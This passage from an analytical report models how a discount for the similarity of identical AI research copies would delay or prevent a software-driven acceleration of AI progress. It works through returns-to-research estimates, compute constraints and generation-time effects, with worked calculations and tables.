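Chan and colleagues leave out the jump and start from today's pace, using an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to $A^{0.39}$. Once software is twice as good, it therefore improves about 1.31 times as fast (2 to the power 0.39), and every doubling takes only 76% of the time that the previous one took.

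For progress to become ten times as fast, $A$ has to double $\log_2(10)/0.39 \approx 8.5$ times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

With a copy exponent, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\gamma\lambda-\beta}$ instead. Without rounding up the last doubling, the time until progress is ten times as fast is (own calculation)

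$$T = 4.5 \times \frac{0.9}{1-2^{-(\gamma\lambda-\beta)}} \text{ months}$$

The 0.9 appears because progress becomes ten times as fast nine-tenths of the way to the moment when the equation predicts infinite progress.

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the exponent on $A$ from 0.39 to 0.25 and lengthens the wait from 17 months to about 25, or 26 with the last doubling rounded up. Lowering γ to 0.8 reduces the exponent to 0.11 and lengthens the wait to about 55 months, so the second reduction of 0.1 adds about 30 months, compared with about eight for the first. If γ is below $\beta/\lambda$, which is $1/r$ or about 0.72, progress doesn't accelerate.

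The diversity discount also increases how much software has to improve, on the same hardware, before progress is ten times as fast. Without the discount, software has to become about 370 times better. With a γ of 0.9 it has to become 10,000 times better, and with a γ of 0.8 more than a billion times better (own calculation). Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress is possible before $r$ falls below 1. In a forecast with a γ of 0.8, progress could therefore accelerate at first but reach the limits of software long before it was ten times as fast.

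Suppose $r$ falls by 0.02 (an invented figure) with each doubling because ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate, while λ stays at 1.40. Without a diversity discount, progress accelerates for 19 doublings and peaks at 18 times today's pace. With a γ of 0.9, it accelerates for 14 doublings and peaks at 3.6 times today's pace. With a γ of 0.8, it accelerates for 7 doublings and peaks at 1.3 times (own calculation). A modest discount can therefore remove most of the acceleration, even though $\gamma r$ starts above 1 in all three cases.

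Values of γ just above and just below the threshold give similar progress at first. With $r$ constant again, progress accelerates at a γ of 0.75 and slows at a γ of 0.70. After two years, software has doubled 5.7 times in the first case and 5.1 times in the second (own calculation). An observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell the two cases apart. In the first case, progress would take more than 12 years to become ten times as fast.

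If automation also made research five times as fast immediately, every doubling would take a fifth as long, and a further tenfold speedup would take about three and a half months instead of 17 (own calculation). A diversity discount would then delay the forecast in two ways, by reducing the initial jump and by slowing the acceleration after it.

### Changing λ without changing the threshold

Since β equals $\lambda/r$, the exponent on $A$ without a copy exponent is

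$$\lambda - \beta = \lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The sign of the acceleration depends only on $r$, but its size also depends on λ. Lowering λ and β by the same proportion therefore reduces the acceleration without changing the threshold.

The table shows how many months it takes for progress to become ten times as fast for different values of λ and γ, with $r$ at 1.39 and the first doubling always taking 4.5 months (own calculation).

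| λ | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 17 | 25 | 55 |
| 1 | 23 | 35 | 76 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 46 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 67 | 151 |

Reducing γ from 1 to 0.8 causes a longer delay than reducing λ from 1.40 to 0.5. The history of human research ties β to λ, so a lower λ comes with a lower β, which offsets some of the delay. That history included no identical copies, so a lower γ has no such offset.

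Two forecasts can also give the same number of months for different reasons, and publishing only that number hides how differently they would respond to new evidence. A λ of 0.4 with no diversity discount gives about 55 months, the same as a λ of 1.40 with a γ of 0.8. If better data lowered $r$ to 1.2, the forecast with the low λ would lengthen to about 90 months, while the one with the diversity discount would no longer accelerate, because $0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$, which is below 1 (own calculation).

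Few published tests directly change the exponent for parallel work. The five-year delay in Kannegieter's test of Davidson's model concerns how soon AI systems take over research, before the acceleration in the table starts. The test doesn't show how a discount would affect the feedback afterwards, or how much more to discount copies than people.

### How much room the estimates leave

The threshold of 0.72 comes from one average of $r$. Other estimates of $r$ allow a larger or smaller diversity discount. The table shows the lowest γ at which progress would not slow down, which is $1/r$ (own calculation). "None" means that progress would slow even if copies were as varied as people.

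| Estimate of $r$ | Threshold at the central estimate | Threshold across the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 0.53 | 0.31 to 0.93 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 0.79 | 0.48 to none |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.83 | 0.28 to none |
| Tadepalli | 0.93 | 0.40 to none |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | None | 0.89 to none |

With a γ of 0.8, the central estimates would therefore still allow an explosion for language models and, barely, computer vision, but not for the other three. $r$ is more uncertain than γ could plausibly be. Even a severe discount wouldn't stop progress from accelerating if the true $r$ were near the top of these intervals, and in most cases γ wouldn't affect whether the threshold is met if $r$ were near the bottom.

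Tadepalli simulated this kind of uncertainty for the model in which the returns to efficiency and to capability must both exceed 1 for an explosion. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the inputs. The capability condition alone held in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on distributions chosen to span published evidence that is noisy and partly out of date.

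A γ of about 0.93 is enough to remove the margin in the central estimate, but the share of simulation draws with an explosion falls more gradually. If γ applied to all efficiency gains, that share would fall from 49% to roughly 40% at a γ of 0.9 and roughly 32% at 0.8 (this report's approximation, based on Tadepalli's published distributions).

The rate of efficiency progress matters much more. An explosion occurred in 85% of draws in the fifth of the simulation where efficiency grew fastest, and in none in the fifth where it grew most slowly. Tadepalli combines four estimates of that rate, which range from 9% to 117% a year (continuously compounded), and gives half the weight to the highest. Using the highest alone would raise the returns to 1.36 and lower the threshold for γ to 0.74, while the lowest alone would put the returns at about 0.1, too low for any argument about the diversity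 of copies to matter (own calculation).

Research input is uncertain too. In Tadepalli's figures, counting experiment compute alongside company staff would raise the growth of research input from about 86% a year (on the same scale) to about 115%. This would lower the returns from 1.07 to 0.8, as much as a γ of 0.75 would (own calculation). The periods also differ, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

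Meeting the conditions in this model also doesn't guarantee a rapid explosion. In Tadepalli's central case, efficiency doubles about every nine months. If λ is 1 and tasks that only humans can do don't limit progress, returns of 1.07 would make progress only 21% faster after three years and ten times as fast after about 15 years (own calculation). Tadepalli's definition counts this as self-sustaining acceleration, but it is far slower than what Chan and colleagues have in mind, which is years of progress happening in months. In this case, a diversity discount large enough to cross the threshold would have little effect on a forecast for the next few years.

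### More copies or better ones

The calculations with γ so far assume that every software improvement adds copies. Some improvements make each AI researcher better instead, and γ shouldn't apply to those.

The 17-month calculation mixes gains in capability with gains in the number of copies. Its first doubling of 4.5 months comes from training efficiency, which leads to more capable systems. The number of copies depends on inference efficiency, or how much compute it takes to run a trained model, which Chan and colleagues say may be improving faster. They can use one equation for both only because they assume that research labor grows in proportion to capability.

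To separate them, let $h$ be the share of software progress that adds copies, with the rest making each copy more skilled. If skill still counts in full, effective research labor grows as $A^{1-h(1-\gamma)}$. The forecaster can therefore replace γ in the earlier formula with

$$\gamma_{\text{overall}} = 1-h(1-\gamma)$$

With a γ of 0.8 and half of progress adding copies, the overall exponent is 0.9, and progress takes 25 months instead of 55 to become ten times as fast. If less than about 28% of progress adds copies, no diversity discount can stop the acceleration (own calculation). The company partly controls this share, since it could use a gain in efficiency to run a larger model instead of more copies.

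Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls growth in the efficiency of AI researchers a "labour explosion" because the model doesn't describe increases in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent. This is a good reason to expect the overall exponent to be higher than γ, but how much higher depends on how much intelligence adds to research, and nobody has a good measure of that.

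The discount doesn't apply to extra speed either. Ord describes an old toy model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers keep Moore's Law going. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. If each doubling instead doubled the number of researchers, with a λ of 0.75, the total would be 4.9 years. Adding a γ of 0.8 would raise it to 5.9 years (own calculation). Computing speed grows without limit in a finite time in all three versions because the model leaves out ideas getting harder to find.

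Tadepalli's returns to efficiency also include gains in skill as well as in the number of copies. An AI system that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, even though the number of copies hasn't changed. If only half of the efficiency gains add copies, γ would have to fall below 0.87, instead of 0.93, to bring the central estimate under 1 (own calculation). The returns to capability measure how quickly AI systems take over tasks that only people could do before, so γ doesn't apply to them.

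In the basic feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the gains come entirely from capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help improve the algorithms. The loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but they see evidence that the figure is rising.

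A copy exponent wouldn't enter this loop directly, because the computing power that runs the AI researchers is fixed. Similarity could still matter if it lowered the return to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1, and a fall to 0.8 would raise the required gain from 15% to about 19% (own calculation). Their estimated gain of 9% is below both thresholds. For a forecaster who expects the gain to pass 15% soon, the higher threshold would only delay the date when the gain is large enough.

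### When experiments are the limit

Copies and any discount on them matter less if the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. How much less depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether it can and got two opposite answers.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company can replace one input with another as prices change. An elasticity above 1 means that labor can replace compute fairly easily, and an elasticity of 0 means that extra labor is useless without extra compute. Their estimate was 2.58 when they treated all research compute as the input, but −0.10 when they used the number of near-frontier experiments instead. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

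How much the discount matters depends on the elasticity. In the notation used here, the condition for an explosion is $\gamma\lambda > \beta$ if the elasticity is above 1, so the diversity discount has its full effect on the threshold. If the elasticity is below 1, the condition is that ideas get easier to find as software advances, which doesn't involve λ or γ. Whitfill and Wu find this second condition fairly implausible, and point out that human researchers alone could set off an explosion if it held.

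At an elasticity of exactly 1, the condition for an explosion is $\gamma(1-w)\lambda > \beta$, where $w$ is the weight of compute in research. With an $r$ of 1.39, γ would have to be above 0.80 if $w$ is 0.1 and above 0.90 if $w$ is 0.2. With a $w$ above 0.28, there would be no explosion even without a diversity discount. Compute appears to account for about two-thirds of research spending, according to a figure Tadepalli takes from Ho and Whitfill. If $w$ were that high, an explosion would require an $r$ above 3 (own calculation). The condition applies only when λ describes labor and compute together. A λ estimated for labor alone already includes the factor $1-w$, so multiplying by it again would count the compute limit twice.

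The table shows how the discount changes the immediate jump when the number of copies rises a thousandfold and experiment compute stays the same (own calculation). λ is 0.5, and compute and labor start with equal weights. The AI Futures Model applies λ to coding labor before combining that labor with compute. In the other rows that include compute, λ applies after the two are combined, as in Whitfill and Wu.

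| How labor and experiments combine | Research speed-up without γ | With γ = 0.8 | Reduction from γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor alone limits research | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Elasticity of 2.58 | 18 | 9.3 | 49% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 29% |
| AI Futures Model, elasticity of 0.87 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Elasticity of 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

γ matters little to a forecaster who already expects experiments to be a severe limit. In the AI Futures example, the discount lowers the speed-up from 4.5 to 3.4, which is a small change compared with the developers' uncertainty about the limit. Since taste in their model doesn't depend on the number of copies, an explosion driven by taste could happen at almost any γ, unless the discount also applied to taste.

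It is unclear which of the two elasticities is right. Both come from only 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how most of these companies divide their compute, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio of one third, although the two sources may define research and training compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the elasticity findings inconclusive.

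The data might not describe automated research. Companies have had good reason to run large experiments while researchers were scarce. A company with a million AI researchers could put much more work into predicting large results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this. If experiments a thousandth of the size are equally informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a one-time gain doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. To change that, the predictions would have to keep improving as models grew. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better predictions.

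If it did, extra copies would become more valuable, and the diversity discount would matter more again. Designing better small experiments might also be work where different approaches help most.

### When each improvement takes time

In the equations above, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord adds a delay, such as the months a company needs to design and train the next model. He calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible.

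If the generation time stays above some minimum, software can't improve without limit in a finite time, because only finitely many loops fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the gain from each loop rises more than in proportion to the quality of the software. The infinite progress in the standard equation requires the generation time to shrink rapidly toward zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

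He also finds it plausible that AI systems shorten the loop until it reaches a minimum length, after which each loop improves software by a fixed proportion. Growth would speed up for a while, settle into a fast exponential, and eventually run out of room for improvement. In that case, a diversity discount could change when the company reaches the maximum pace without changing the pace itself.

For example, suppose each loop takes at least a month and doubles software quality. If doublings initially take 4.5 months, the company reaches the maximum pace of one doubling a month after about 15 months without a diversity discount, 22 months with a γ of 0.9 and 48 months with a γ of 0.8 (own calculation). Once they reach that pace, all three forecasts grow equally fast. The minimum loop time removes the most extreme part of the acceleration, but the discount still delays the maximum pace by up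 to 33 months.

A loop probably wouldn't always double quality, though. A company with more varied researchers might try better ideas before each training run and so gain more from the run. γ would then affect the gain per loop, even if the loop's length were fixed. If similar copies gained 50% per monthly loop and varied ones gained 100%, software would improve about 130-fold in a year with similar copies and 4,096-fold with varied ones (own calculation). So the discount can still matter when the generation time is fixed, but a forecast has to specify whether extra ideas shorten the loop, improve its result, or do neither.

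Ord also shows that accelerating growth can be fragile when it depends on researchers helping each other. In one of his examples, each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Any effect that makes ideas harder to find or leads researchers to duplicate work could easily change this. For instance, if the number of copies were raised to the power 0.95, growth would eventually fall below exponential (own calculation). Collaboration would still raise the growth rate at first, possibly for a long time, so an early speed-up wouldn't show whether growth would keep accelerating.
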